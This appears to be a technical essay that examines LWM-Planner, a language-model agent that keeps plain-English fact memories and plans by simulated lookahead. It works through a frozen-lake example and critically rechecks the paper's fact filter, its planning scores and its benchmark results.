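# Fact memories written by language models as readable world models for agents: what they make visible and what they lose

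## Agents, world models and the places an agent can keep what it learns

A fact memory is a list of short sentences, such as "(1,0) is a hole", that a language-model agent writes about its environment. The agent adds entries after each attempt at a task, prunes the list from time to time, and consults it before it acts to predict where its next moves would lead. Anyone can read the entries because they are in plain English. Most machine-learning systems keep what they have learned in a very large set of numerical parameters, which people can't read in the same way.

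LWM-Planner, short for "LLM-based World Model Planning Agent" (LLM stands for large language model), works this way. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes its prompts, its planning procedure and its results in several text-only environments.

An agent here is a language model that repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and receives the result. An ordinary program connects the model to its environment, which may be a website, a simulated kitchen or a game. The program inserts each observation into a text prompt, sends the prompt to the model, extracts the chosen action from the reply and passes it to the environment.

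### The frozen lake

One of the games is TextFrozenLake, a text version of a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. The running example is a single 4×4 board:

```
         col 0   col 1   col 2   col 3
row 0      S       .       H       H
row 1      H       .       .       H
row 2      H       H       .       .
row 3      H       H       H       G
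```

S marks the start, G the goal and H a hole, and a dot marks safe ice. Coordinates are written (row, column), so the start is (0,0), the goal is (3,3), and a move down from the start leads to (1,0). The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move off the edge leaves it where it was.

After every action the environment returns a reward, a number that is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt, from the reset at the start tile until the agent reaches the goal, falls into a hole or uses up its 24 steps. The trajectory is the full record of an episode, with its observations, actions, rewards and outcome. The trajectory of LWM-Planner's first episode is a single step, in which the agent moved down from (0,0) into the hole at (1,0) and received −1.

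The program that builds the boards ensures that each one has a solution by shuffling three moves right and three moves down into a path from start to goal. It marks the tiles on that path as ice and turns every other tile into a hole with probability 90%. Here all nine other tiles became holes, which happens on about 39% of boards (0.9 to the ninth power). That leaves one safe route of six moves: right, down, right, down, right, down. Any other move ends the episode, unless the agent steps back along the route or bumps into the edge.

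The agent receives a written description of the game instead of a map. The description gives the grid size, the start and goal positions, the rewards, the density of holes and the guarantee that a path exists. After that, each observation covers only the tile under the agent, as in "You are at (0, 1) on ice." So the agent knows all the rules but not where the holes are, and it has to learn most of that by falling into them. Holt and colleagues write that it can learn this only by falling into each hole at least once, which is slightly too strong. Only two moves lead off the start tile, and a path must exist, so an agent that has fallen into (1,0) can work out that (0,1) is safe without trying it.

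### World models

A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict the next observation and reward after an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the term's many uses, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A world model used for planning takes the history so far, h = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action, together with a candidate action aₜ, and predicts the next observation oₜ₊₁. A policy instead maps the history to a choice of action. An agent can have a policy without any explicit world model, but it needs a world model to plan by lookahead, which means simulating several steps ahead and comparing the predicted outcomes.

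A world model does not need to capture everything. The map of the frozen lake above leaves out the thickness of the ice, but it is as good as a perfect model because an agent can use it to predict the result of every move.

Zhu also points out that history is useful even to an agent that can observe its physical state exactly, if the agent does not know the environment, because past transitions reveal how that environment behaves. Memory therefore matters even in a game this simple. The agent on the lake always knows which tile it is standing on, but it does not know what the surrounding tiles are. Since a fall ends the episode, what the agent learns from it can only help in a later episode.

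The world model in LWM-Planner has two parts, which Holt and colleagues describe as the set of facts and the language model's own ability to simulate. The facts cover the particulars of this lake. The language model supplies general knowledge from its training, for instance that stepping into a hole is bad and that "down" raises the row number, and it relies on that knowledge where the facts run out. A person who reads the list of facts therefore sees only part of the world model, because the list doesn't show what the language model learned in training.

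In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) observe that current agents spread their knowledge of task and environment over prompts, model weights, databases, tools and controller code, which makes that knowledge hard to inspect and update. They recommend moving it into explicit structures that a developer can examine. A fact memory partly does this for knowledge of the environment's state.

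### Why a model with fixed weights forgets

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that training adjusts. In most agents they stay fixed afterwards, so only the prompt and some randomness in the sampling vary from one call to the next. If the prompt doesn't mention the fall into (1,0), the model has no information about it. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, calls this the statelessness of language models. It defines an agent's memory as an external store that connects the fixed knowledge in the weights with a changing environment.

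ReAct, a widely used agent design from 2023, has no such store. It repeatedly asks the model to write down a thought and then an action. In the version that Holt and colleagues ran as a baseline, the agent keeps only a buffer of at most 51 recent observations and actions in its prompt. All their language-model agents used the same frozen model, gpt-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. On the board above, ReAct played 83 episodes in 150 steps and never reached the goal. It moved down from the start into (1,0) in episodes 0, 3, 4, 5, 7 and many later ones. General ability can't reveal where the holes are on a newly generated random board, though a stronger model might guess better.

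### One fall, five records

An agent can keep what it learns from experience by changing its model's weights or by storing something outside them. The stored information can take several forms, and each would record the fall into (1,0) differently.

| Form | What the fall into (1,0) leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Weights | Slightly different parameter values, which make "down" a less likely reply at (0,0) |
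| Raw episode | At (0,0) on start; moved down; reward −1; now at (1,0) on a hole; failure |
| Lesson | "Avoid moving into holes by evaluating the safety of the next position" |
| Atomic fact | "(1,0) is a hole." |
| Rule or code | `if position == (0,0): forbid("down")` |

Two of the agents in the tests by Holt and colleagues wrote the lesson (shortened here) and the atomic fact after this fall. The raw episode condenses the log, and the entries for weights and code are illustrations.

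Memory stored in a model's weights takes up no room in the prompt, whereas a text memory takes up room on every turn. However, *Learning to Remember*, a 2026 survey, notes that memory inside the model is harder to inspect and edit. It can also be unreliable. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained information about users into a model's weights and compared the result with a text store. The weights did well on recent material, but facts were lost as they aged, and the model failed to detect when a fact had never entered its memory. Remembering users is a different task from mapping a lake, but the second weakness would be serious in mapping because an agent has to distinguish a tile known to be safe from one it has never visited.

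Raw episodes are at the other extreme. *Skill-Pro* (2026) describes them as the most basic form of external memory, in which the agent stores what happened and later retrieves whole or partial episodes as precedents. Raw episodes keep everything in the record, but they pile up without limit. They are also hard to recombine for new purposes, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. An agent that needs to know about (1,0) has to find the right episode and draw the conclusion again each time.

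A lesson is general advice that the agent distils from experience. The best-known source is the agent in *Reflexion* (2023), which uses language models in separate roles. An actor chooses the actions, an evaluator scores the outcome, and a self-reflection model turns the result into verbal advice for the next attempt. The trajectory serves as short-term memory and the advice as long-term memory. The version that Holt and colleagues used as their second baseline writes a lesson of at most about twenty words after each episode and keeps five lessons.

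Reflexion's first lesson, shown in the table, is true of every frozen lake, so it doesn't help the agent find the holes in this one. Its second lesson, written after a fall into (0,2), was more useful because it warned against moving right from (0,1). The agent reached the goal in episode 5 but fell into (0,2) again in episode 7. Holt and colleagues suggest that the general wording of the lessons or the small buffer may be the cause. The buffer is more likely, because if the agent wrote one lesson per episode and kept the latest five, the warning from episode 1 was gone by episode 7. LWM-Planner can store 200 facts, so the comparison between lessons and facts is partly a comparison between a small memory and a large one.

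An atomic fact still differs in form from advice. It is one short sentence that states one thing about the environment and leaves open what to do about it. "(1,0) is a hole" applies whether the agent approaches from above, from below or from the right, while advice against moving down from (0,0) covers only the first of these. A simulator has to predict what happens if the agent steps there, and the fact supplies that information too. But the fact still has to be turned into a decision, which the planner does in LWM-Planner.

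Rules and code fix an agent's behaviour more firmly, since a computer can execute code without a language model to interpret it.

The label "symbolic", which is often applied to facts of this kind and which Holt and colleagues use themselves, fits only loosely. Their theoretical section defines facts as predicates, such as `obstacle_at((x,y))`, that are either true or false in a given state. The working system stores strings of text, which they concede lack the precise semantics of predicates in classical symbolic AI. For example, LWM-Planner recorded "(0,1) is ice" after its first success and added "(0,1) is not a hole" four episodes later. A logic program with the rule that ice is not a hole would have derived the second statement from the first. A program that compares strings treats them as two different entries, and only a language model reading both can recognise that one makes the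 other superfluous.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

Holt and colleagues claim that atomic facts provide "a degree of transparency" into what the agent has learned, which can help with debugging and oversight. They add that the way the language model gets from the facts to a prediction remains complex. The claim is reasonable but imprecise, because "transparency" covers three properties that a memory can have separately.

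Legibility means a person can understand an entry, as anyone who knows the coordinates can understand "(1,0) is a hole". Completeness means the memory contains everything the agent's predictions depend on, including anything the language model would otherwise supply from its training or the rest of the prompt. Faithfulness means the agent's behaviour depends on the content of the entries, so changing the entry to "(1,0) is ice" would make the agent treat that tile as safe.

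Plain English gives a list the first property but doesn't affect the other two. A model could ignore a clear list, or follow it while relying just as much on assumptions the list leaves out.

The list raises two separate questions. The first is whether a reader can use it to understand and correct the agent. The second is which information that matters for decisions disappears from the list, or never enters it, without anyone noticing. A reader may understand every entry and correct every false one, yet still miss an omission. If "(3,2) is a hole" drops out of the memory, the remaining entries are still true, and nothing in the list shows that a fact is missing.

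## How facts are extracted from an episode and checked

LWM-Planner updates its memory only between episodes. When an episode ends, the program that runs the agent turns the trajectory into text and sends it to the language model with a request for new facts. The program adds the reply to the list of facts, and the agent plans with the updated list throughout the next episode. In a game where mistakes don't end the episode, the agent therefore has only its recent history as a record of what it has learned since the episode began.

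### The request for new facts

The request contains the environment description, the facts already in memory and a summary of the episode. The summary starts with the outcome and total reward, then lists each step on its own line, with the observation, action, reward and next observation. For episode 0 on the frozen lake, the summary contains a failure, a total reward of −1 and one line for the single step.

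Holt and colleagues ask the model for "minimal new atomic facts" that would have improved its predictions of the next reward or the next state's value. (A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting slightly less.) They also tell it to write concisely for other agents to read, leave out anything already on the list, and return nothing if it has learned nothing.

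This criterion favours facts that would have corrected a wrong prediction, rather than a full record of the episode. If the model would have predicted ice at (1,0) and the agent fell into a hole there, the useful fact is that (1,0) is a hole. Holt and colleagues compare the task to abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for an observation. Their specification allows both facts that the agent observed and facts that the model can reliably infer from the trajectory.

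The request also specifies several times that the facts must hold "at beginning of episode". This condition makes no difference on the lake, where nothing moves, but it matters in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which Holt and colleagues also tested the agent. The agent carries objects from place to place in that game, so "the mug is on the desk" could be true when an episode ends and false after the reset.

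The model's reply has one field for its reasoning and one for the list of facts. Only the facts go into the memory, so an entry does not include the reasoning behind it or the step it came from. The program converts the entries to lower case and deletes exact duplicates.

### Five episodes on the lake

The log from the 4×4 board shows what this request produced.

| Episode | Moves | End | Facts added |
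|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | down | hole | "(1,0) is a hole" |
| 1 | right, down, down | hole | "(2,1) is a hole" |
| 2 | right, right | hole | "(0,2) is a hole" |
| 3 | right, down, right, right | hole | "(1,3) is a hole" |
| 4 | right, down, right, down, right, down | goal | (0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (2,2) and (2,3) are ice, in five entries; "(3,3) is the goal" |

Each failure added only one entry, although the agent had also crossed safe tiles on the way. By the end of episode 3 the agent had stood on (0,1) three times, on (1,1) twice and on (1,2) once, and the model had recorded none of this. The criterion probably explains the omission, because recording that a tile is ice does not improve the predictions of a model that already treats unknown tiles as safe.

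The omission still matters for planning. After episode 3 the list contained only four holes, so it did not distinguish (1,1), which the agent had crossed twice, from (2,0), which it had never seen. The raw episodes would have shown this difference. The agent should have very different expectations of the two tiles, because nine in ten tiles off the path are holes.

"(3,3) is the goal" has the opposite problem, since the environment description already gives the goal's position. Holt and colleagues rule out such repetition in their specification, but the prompt explicitly forbids only duplicates of facts on the list. Its sample reply includes `goal_at(3,3)`, which may have encouraged the model to write a similar entry.

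On the same board, one of Reflexion's lessons is only a warning against moving down from (1,1), whereas the fact "(2,1) is a hole" covers every way into that hole. But it's not clear that facts helped the agent reach the goal sooner. Holt and colleagues describe Reflexion's first success as notably slower, but their count in the same passage is 16 steps for both agents. That count is doubtful too, because it includes four failed episodes for Reflexion, while a first success in episode 5 implies five. The agents differed more clearly afterwards, when Reflexion fell into a hole it had already found.

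### What counts as atomic

In logic, a sentence is atomic if it cannot be broken down into simpler sentences and words such as "and", "not" or "if". LWM-Planner stored "(1,0) is a hole", which is atomic, and "(0,1) is not a hole", which is not. Holt and colleagues use "atomic" more loosely, to mean a minimal useful statement in text, and they give the model no fixed vocabulary. Their prompts include `hole@(1,1)`, `hole_at(1,1)` and `hole_at(row=1,col=1)` as examples of how to record a hole, but the agent on the lake wrote ordinary sentences instead.

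If facts are defined by their usefulness, they can be sentences of different kinds. "(1,0) is a hole" describes a place, "Moving off the edge leaves you where you were" would describe dynamics (what an action does), and "Avoid (1,0)" would be advice. The lake's memory contains no entries about dynamics because the description already gives the rules, but Holt and colleagues' general examples of facts include a statement that some action leads to failure.

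One way to recognise advice is to imagine that the goal of the game changes. If the game began to reward falls, "(1,0) is a hole" would still be true, but "avoid (1,0)" would be bad advice. This test works well for plain cases and less well for the following ones:

- **"Door Z is locked."** Holt and colleagues give this as an example of a fact. It describes a place, but it is useful because it predicts that an attempt to open the door will fail. It also stops being true as soon as the agent unlocks the door.
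- **"(2,2) is safe."** This could mean that the agent can stand there without falling, which is true. It could also mean that (2,2) is a good place to be, which depends on the next move, since two of its four neighbours are holes.
- **"(0,1) is worth 0.96."** The goal is five moves from (0,1) along the safe route. If each further step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, the reward of 1 is worth 0.99⁴ there, or about 0.96. The figure is right for an agent that then follows the safe route and wrong for any other, so the sentence presupposes a complete plan while looking like a measurement.

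Requesting facts that improve predictions of value encourages entries like the last one. The logged entries from the lake don't have this problem because they all describe tiles. But that may be due more to the lake, where tiles are all there is to learn about, than to the method.

### The predictive-consistency filter

A language model can write false facts, so Holt and colleagues describe a "predictive-consistency filter" that tests each candidate fact. The filter replays the episode just played and keeps a fact only if it improves the simulator's predictions. The simulator is the same language model, prompted to predict the next observation, the reward and whether the episode ends.

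The filter has two versions. The deployed agent uses the lighter one, for which Holt and colleagues give no formula. They define the stronger one in an appendix and use it for supplementary validation, including an audit with false facts.

In the stronger version, the simulator predicts each step of the episode with the candidate fact in its prompt and again without it. Both predictions use temperature 0, a setting at which the model gives its most probable reply instead of sampling. The loss for step t is

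ℓₜ = |r̂ₜ − rₜ| + [d̂ₜ₊₁ ≠ dₜ₊₁] + dist(ôₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward, d records whether the episode ended, o is the observation, and a hat marks a prediction. The bracket equals 1 if the simulator was wrong about the ending and 0 otherwise. The last term is an edit distance, roughly the share of words that one would have to change to turn the predicted observation into the real one. All three terms have equal weight by default.

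The loss L for the episode is the average of ℓₜ over all its steps. The filter accepts a fact f if

L(without f) − L(with f) ≥ η

and the default threshold η is 0. If the two losses are exactly equal, the filter accepts the fact only if it is novel, meaning that no existing fact already covers it.

Suppose that in episode 0 the simulator has no facts and predicts that a move down from the start leads to "You are at (1,0) on ice", with a reward of 0, and that the episode continues. In fact the agent was "at (1,0) on hole", received −1, and the episode ended. The reward error is 1, the termination error is 1, and one of the six words in the observation is wrong, so the loss is 1 + 1 + 1/6, or about 2.17. (The last term varies a little with how the program splits the sentence.) With "(1,0) is a hole" in the prompt, the simulator should predict all three correctly, which reduces the loss to 0,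 so the filter accepts the fact.

Averaging makes the same kind of discovery count for less in a longer episode. If the simulator predicts the first three steps of episode 3 correctly, the fact about (1,3) improves the loss by only a quarter as much, about 0.54. This doesn't affect which facts are accepted while the threshold is 0, but Holt and colleagues also use the improvement to rank facts when there are too many for the prompt. A hole that the agent found on its first move would then outrank one that it found on its fourth, although they are equally fatal.

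The edit distance has a different weakness, because it measures wording rather than meaning. Holt and colleagues list this among their typical failures and suggest a fixed template for observations. In a game where most steps bring no reward and don't end the episode, the edit distance is the only term that can show that a fact helps. If an agent opens a drawer and finds a mug, a fact about the mug can lower the loss only by bringing the predicted sentence closer to the real one. A sentence that only gave the simulator the game's usual phrasing could lower the loss in the same way.

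### Testing a fact on the episode it came from

Holt and colleagues say the filter measures "held-out" prediction error, a term normally reserved for data not used in learning. But here the model reads the whole episode before writing the fact. They acknowledge that the filter works with hindsight and is not a causal test, and they leave checks across several episodes to future work.

The formula cannot distinguish a true fact from an overgeneralisation that predicts the episode equally well. After episode 0, for example, the model could have written "moving down leads to a hole". This is false, but it predicts the only step of that episode perfectly, so it improves the loss by 2.17, the same amount as the true fact.

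The agent also discards any fact that observations in the following episode contradict. This safeguard would have worked here, because episode 1 included a safe move down from (0,1) to (1,1). But it works only if the agent makes such a move. An agent that predicts a fall for every move down has a reason to avoid them all, so it may never see the counterexample.

A larger sample of experience reduces this risk. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tests plain-language hypotheses about the dynamics, rather than the places, of a text game in which the player grows plants and animals by combining objects, such as water and a seed. One copy of a small language model, Phi-3-mini, proposes a set of hypotheses, and another copy, with that set in its prompt, calculates how probable the observed outcomes are. The new set replaces the current one if it makes those outcomes more probable, and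 only occasionally if it makes them less probable.

WorldLLM also tests its hypotheses on the data used to generate them, but each round supplies 150 transitions, whereas LWM-Planner's first episode supplied one. Because WorldLLM scores hypotheses by probability, it also registers partial improvements, such as a fact that raises the probability of the correct answer, "hole", from 10% to 40%. LWM-Planner's filter gives that fact no credit if "ice" remains the most probable answer.

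Levy and colleagues then measured the predictions on a separate test set of 168 transitions. When they collected the experience with scripted policies, the hypotheses improved predictions for every type of transition. Experience from random moves, however, gave the best predictions of simple movement and the worst predictions of how things grow, because random play is mostly movement. LWM-Planner's filter depends even more on how the agent behaves, since it tests each fact on what the agent did in one episode.

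### The audit with false facts

Holt and colleagues tested whether a false but convenient fact could pass the stronger version of the filter. They took a trajectory from the lake that ended in a hole, added one sentence at a time to the simulator's prompt, and reported the prediction and the filter's decision. The table below combines their results with the loss their formula gives for the final step. The calculation assumes that the simulator predicts the episode will end at a goal and continue on a safe tile, and that it gets one word of the observation wrong.

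| Added sentence | Predicted reward | Loss at the fall | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1/6 | – |
| "(0,2) is a hole" | −1 | 0 | Accept |
| "(0,2) is a goal" | +1 | 2 + 0 + 1/6 | Reject |
| "(0,2) is safe" | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1/6 | Reject |
| "The sky is blue" | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1/6 | Reject |

The decisions are all sensible, but they don't follow from the appendix rule. "The sky is blue" changes no prediction, so it produces a tie, and no existing fact covers it. The rule for ties would therefore accept it.

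The two dangerous sentences seem to have the same problem, since both are novel and both tie with the empty prompt at 2.17. Without any facts, the simulator already predicts that (0,2) is safe, so adding "(0,2) is safe" doesn't change its prediction. The false goal doubles the reward error but removes the termination error, because reaching a goal also ends the episode. Holt and colleagues describe the error as "high" without facts and "very high" with either of these sentences, but they give no figures, so their simulator's predictions may have differed in ways they don't report.

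The main text gives a stricter rule, which keeps a fact only if the error decreases. That rule reproduces every decision in the audit, so the tie rule is probably the mistake. However, if the simulator predicts ice wherever it has no information, adding "(0,1) is ice" never reduces the error, and the stricter rule would reject it. The memory would then lose the entries that distinguish a tile the agent has crossed from one it has never seen.

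The audit is also an easy test, because each false sentence about (0,2) contradicts the trajectory. Holt and colleagues did not try a false sentence that fits the trajectory, like the claim about moving down after episode 0, and this filter is least able to catch such sentences.

### Whether the agent used the filter

The audit concerns the stronger version, and it's hard to tell what the deployed check does. Holt and colleagues call the deployed check "model-internal rather than ground truth", but they also describe it as a reduction in prediction error on the replayed episode. Measuring that error requires comparing the prediction with a recorded outcome, which is ground truth.

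It is also uncertain whether the check ran in every experiment. Holt and colleagues list the filter among the agent's steps in their abstract, and a sample configuration in the appendix sets its weights and threshold. But their pseudocode for the memory update has no filter step between extracting new facts and merging them with the old ones, which is followed by optional compression. Their implementation notes, written to let an outside engineer rebuild the agent, give the same sequence.

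The log from the lake fits the pseudocode better than it fits the abstract. "(3,3) is the goal" repeats the description, so it should not have improved any prediction, and a strict filter would have rejected it. A strict filter would also have rejected later entries about tiles the agent never visited, because they could not affect predictions for the episode just played. The tie rule could have let these entries through, but it could not have let through "(0,1) is not a hole", because "(0,1) is ice" was already on the list and covers it.

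Simulator errors might explain some of these entries, but a simpler explanation is that no filter was running when Holt and colleagues recorded the log. The same log accompanies an earlier version of their method section, which describes adding new facts to the memory without any check, so the log may be older than the filter. Readers therefore can't assume that an entry passed a test, only that the model wrote it after some episode and that nothing has removed it since.

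## How the agent plans with its facts, and how well it does

LWM-Planner chooses each move by sending a series of prompts to its language model, and its facts can influence its moves only through these prompts.

### Three calls and a recursion

The planner makes three kinds of call to the model, all at temperature 0:

- `propose_actions` returns up to four legal actions that look worth trying from an observation.
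- `simulate_step` takes an observation and an action, and predicts the next observation, the reward and whether the episode ends.
- `estimate_value` predicts the total future reward from an observation.

Every call includes the environment description, the facts and the recent history. The planner starts from the real observation, requests actions and simulates each one. If a simulated action ends the episode, its future value is zero. Otherwise the planner repeats the process from the predicted observation until it has simulated three moves in a row, then requests a value estimate.

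The planner then works backwards and gives each action the score

Q = r′ − λ + γV(o′)

where r′ is the predicted reward, o′ the predicted observation and V(o′) its value. The step penalty λ makes longer routes score worse, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The value of a position inside the search is the score of its best action. The agent makes the best first move in the real environment, receives the real observation and plans again from the beginning.

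Holt and colleagues default to γ = 0.99 and a penalty of λ = 0.02, although their sample configuration uses a penalty of 0.01. If the agent is at (0,0) on the frozen lake and its memory contains "(1,0) is a hole", the simulator should predict that moving down gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. With the default penalty, the score is −1 − 0.02 + 0 = −1.02.

Moving right leads along the safe route. After right, down and right the agent would be at (1,2), three moves from the goal, where a good estimate of the value is 0.99², or about 0.98. Working backwards from there gives:

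- third move: 0 − 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.95
- second move: 0 − 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.92
- first move: 0 − 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.92 = 0.89

The agent therefore moves right. Without the fact, a simulator that predicts ice on unknown tiles would also give the move down a score of 0.89, because that route looks just as short. The program breaks ties by taking the action that the model proposed first, which would explain why the agent moved down in episode 0. The fact lowers the score of that move by 1.91.

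### A guess counts as much as a fact

The simulator returns one outcome for each action, not a probability. At the start of the game, (1,0) has a 45% chance of being a hole, because the guaranteed path avoids it half the time and a tile off the path has a 90% chance of being a hole. Ice is therefore more likely, but a planner that weighed both outcomes would score the move at about 0.03 instead of 0.89, even if everything after it went well.

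This weakness probably caused the agent's fall in episode 5, right after its first success. At (2,2), the agent could move right to (2,3), which its memory listed as ice, or down to (3,2), which it had never visited. Both tiles are next to the goal. If the simulator predicts ice for both, both moves score 0.95, and the fact about (2,3) doesn't affect the choice. The agent moved down and fell into a hole.

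Given the agent's facts and the rules of the game, (3,2) had about an 82% chance of being a hole. The known holes ruled out every other route, so the guaranteed path had to pass through either (2,3) or (3,2). Because (2,3) was ice, it was ten times as likely as (3,2) to be the one on the path. A person could work this out from the list of facts, but the planner's formula has no term for it.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) presents WorldEvolver, which gives a fixed language model a memory of past transitions and written rules. Unlike LWM-Planner, WorldEvolver filters the model's predictions by confidence, because unreliable predictions can mislead the agent.

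### What one move costs

With a depth of 3 and four actions at each position, a full search needs 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 proposals, 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulations and 64 value estimates. That is 169 calls for one real move, compared with one for ReAct. The search is smaller when simulated episodes end early, and the program can reuse replies to identical calls. Holt and colleagues estimate that reuse cuts the number of simulations to about 60% of the full count, but they recommend reusing a reply only when the full simulated history matches. That history differs on every branch, so this kind of reuse would save no calls within a single search.

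On ALFWorld, LWM-Planner used a reported 827,931 tokens (words or parts of words), about 23 times as many as ReAct's 35,530. A step took 58.6 seconds with LWM-Planner and 11.1 with ReAct. The token totals supposedly cover 300 steps, but at ReAct's average of 1,045 tokens per call, its total amounts to only 34 calls. The totals therefore can't cover a full run, though the ratio may still be about right.

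### Returns in five environments

Holt and colleagues ran every agent on GPT-4o for 300 steps in each environment and added up the rewards. An agent that finished early started another episode, so the total return reflects how often it succeeded.

Besides the frozen lake and three ALFWorld tasks, the experiments used CrafterMini, a game on a 5×5 grid in which the player collects wood, stone and iron to make an iron pickaxe. The player loses 1 point per step and earns 10, 20 and 50 points for the three pickaxes made along the way.

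The LWM-Planner paper compares its agent with several others. Tree-of-Thought searches over possible continuations but keeps no memory between episodes. Retrieval-Augmented Planning retrieves whole past trajectories to guide its search. "ReAct with facts" has the same memory as LWM-Planner, including extraction and compression, but chooses its moves without search. The ± figures below are 95% confidence intervals.

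| Agent | Frozen lake 4×4 | CrafterMini | ALFWorld-A | ALFWorld-B | ALFWorld-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWM-Planner | 31.8 ± 20.4 | 150.3 ± 44.9 | 21.3 ± 9.5 | 22.9 ± 12.1 | 19.5 ± 8.4 |
| ReAct with facts | 20.2 ± 12.2 | 149.7 ± 55.5 | 4.7 ± 2.5 | 15.5 ± 6.5 | 10.6 ± 3.7 |
| ReAct | −265.2 ± 33.6 | 92.0 ± 57.2 | 12.6 ± 0.4 | 12.8 ± 0.5 | 12.5 ± 0.4 |
| Reflexion | −61.1 ± 4.8 | 87.2 ± 51.5 | 11.0 ± 0.0 | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 11.3 ± 0.4 |
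| Retrieval-Augmented Planning | −83.3 ± 20.9 | 0.8 ± 69.0 | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 17.8 ± 1.8 | 14.2 ± 2.7 |
| Tree-of-Thought | −56.2 ± 4.8 | 51.4 ± 118.6 | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 5.2 ± 1.8 |
| Random moves | −80.0 ± 4.5 | −289.0 ± 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LWM-Planner has the highest average in every column. The maximum score on the lake is 50, which an agent gets by walking the six-step route 50 times. If an agent fell five times, as LWM-Planner did in its first six episodes, and then never fell again, it would score 42 on the board from the running example. ReAct does worse than random moves because it walks straight into a hole and starts again, while half of all random moves from the start tile bump harmlessly into the edge.

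### What facts add and what search adds

Running ReAct with facts separates the effect of the facts from the effect of search on the small lake. Adding facts to ReAct raises the return by 285 points, and adding search raises it by another 12. Combining the two confidence intervals gives the second gain a margin of about ±24, so these runs don't show that search helps on this lake. Search may add little here because an agent that knows which neighbouring tiles are holes rarely needs to look three moves ahead.

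On CrafterMini, search makes no visible difference, with averages of 150.3 and 149.7, and the agent without search needed fewer steps per success, 41 against 47. On ALFWorld-A, the agent with facts but no search did worse than plain ReAct, while the agent with facts and search did better than both. Search added about 17 points, well outside the margin of error. On ALFWorld-B and C it added 7 and 9 points, and the combined intervals include zero.

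It's harder to tell what search does without facts. Holt and colleagues use Tree-of-Thought and Retrieval-Augmented Planning as "search-only" baselines, but Retrieval-Augmented Planning has a memory, because it stores raw episodes. It beat ReAct with facts on ALFWorld-B and C. Tree-of-Thought has no memory of this kind, but its planner and prompts differ from LWM-Planner's. Holt and colleagues don't report results for LWM-Planner with an empty list of facts, which would be the obvious test.

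They cite an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes parts of a system, as evidence that facts matter most and that unguided search can do harm. But the ablation varies only the depth and branching of the search. Every version uses facts, so the experiment can't isolate what they contribute.

The results don't settle how much search is best either. On CrafterMini, searching two actions per position scored 334, while the default of four scored 119. One ALFWorld result is 21 ± 228.7, which is what the standard formula gives for two runs that scored 3 and 39. Two of the lake results have no interval, presumably because each comes from a single run.

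Search might help more on larger lakes. Holt and colleagues report these results on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best agent scores 100. On a 6×6 board, LWM-Planner scored 100 and ReAct with facts scored 91. On an 8×8 board, LWM-Planner scored 100 ± 90 and ReAct with facts, which has no recorded success there, scored 18 ± 156. The 8×8 gap is the largest advantage for search on any lake, but it comes from three runs per agent. The step counts are also doubtful, because ReAct with facts is reported to have taken 77 steps per success on the 6×6 board, where an episode ends after 40.

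More search without facts did not help on the small lake. Tree-of-Thought used about ten times as many tokens per move at depth 5 as at depth 1, but its return stayed close to −50. In the same test, LWM-Planner scored 8.0 ± 8.6 at depth 2 with about 4,000 tokens per move, and ReAct with facts scored 2.3 ± 17.6 with about 1,160. So ReAct with facts achieved most of the planner's improvement over ReAct without facts, using less than a third of the planner's tokens.

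Some of the token counts in that comparison are odd. LWM-Planner's reported count is lower at depth 2 than at depth 1, although with four actions per position it should make 41 calls at depth 2 and only 9 at depth 1. The counts for Retrieval-Augmented Planning at depths 2 and 3 are exactly two and three times the count at depth 1, which suggests they were extrapolated rather than measured.

Holt and colleagues also repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. They label the scores as normalised, but random moves score −27.8 on the lake and exactly −100 on CrafterMini instead of 0, so the numbers look like raw returns from 100-step runs. On the lake, LWM-Planner was the only agent with a positive average, 3.0 ± 2.1 at depth 2, against −3.4 ± 7.4 for ReAct with facts. On ALFWorld-A, ReAct with facts did better, scoring 11.4 against at most 3.5 for LWM-Planner. No agent solved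 ALFWorld-B. A weaker model therefore gains little from the search, perhaps because it also has to simulate the outcomes.

### Faster successes and more failures

An agent gets 1 point for each success in ALFWorld, so its return is the number of times it solved the same task in one run. On ALFWorld-A, ReAct averaged 12.6 successes at 24.7 steps each. That took practically all of its 300 steps, so it was slow but almost never failed. LWM-Planner needed only 8.4 steps per success, but its 21.3 successes took about 180 steps, so it used the other 120 on failed attempts. ReAct with facts used more than 230 steps on failed attempts.

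The full set of 134 ALFWorld tasks shows the same trade-off.

| Agent | Average return | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| LWM-Planner | 10.4 ± 1.4 | 91.8% |
| ReAct with facts | 8.5 ± 0.9 | 98.5% |
| ReAct | 5.0 ± 0.1 | 100% |
| Reflexion | 4.4 ± 0.1 | 92.5% |

LWM-Planner scored twice as high as ReAct on average, but it never solved 11 of the 134 tasks, and ReAct solved all 11. Holt and colleagues describe this as nearly matching ReAct's success rate with better plans. That description is fair for someone who wants one task done many times, but ReAct is the better agent for someone who wants each task done once, and it costs far less to run.

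The planner's results also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. LWM-Planner had a higher return than ReAct with facts on 71 tasks, a lower return on 59 and the same return on 4. On task 60, LWM-Planner succeeded 29 times and ReAct with facts never did, while on task 117 ReAct with facts succeeded 28 times and LWM-Planner never did.

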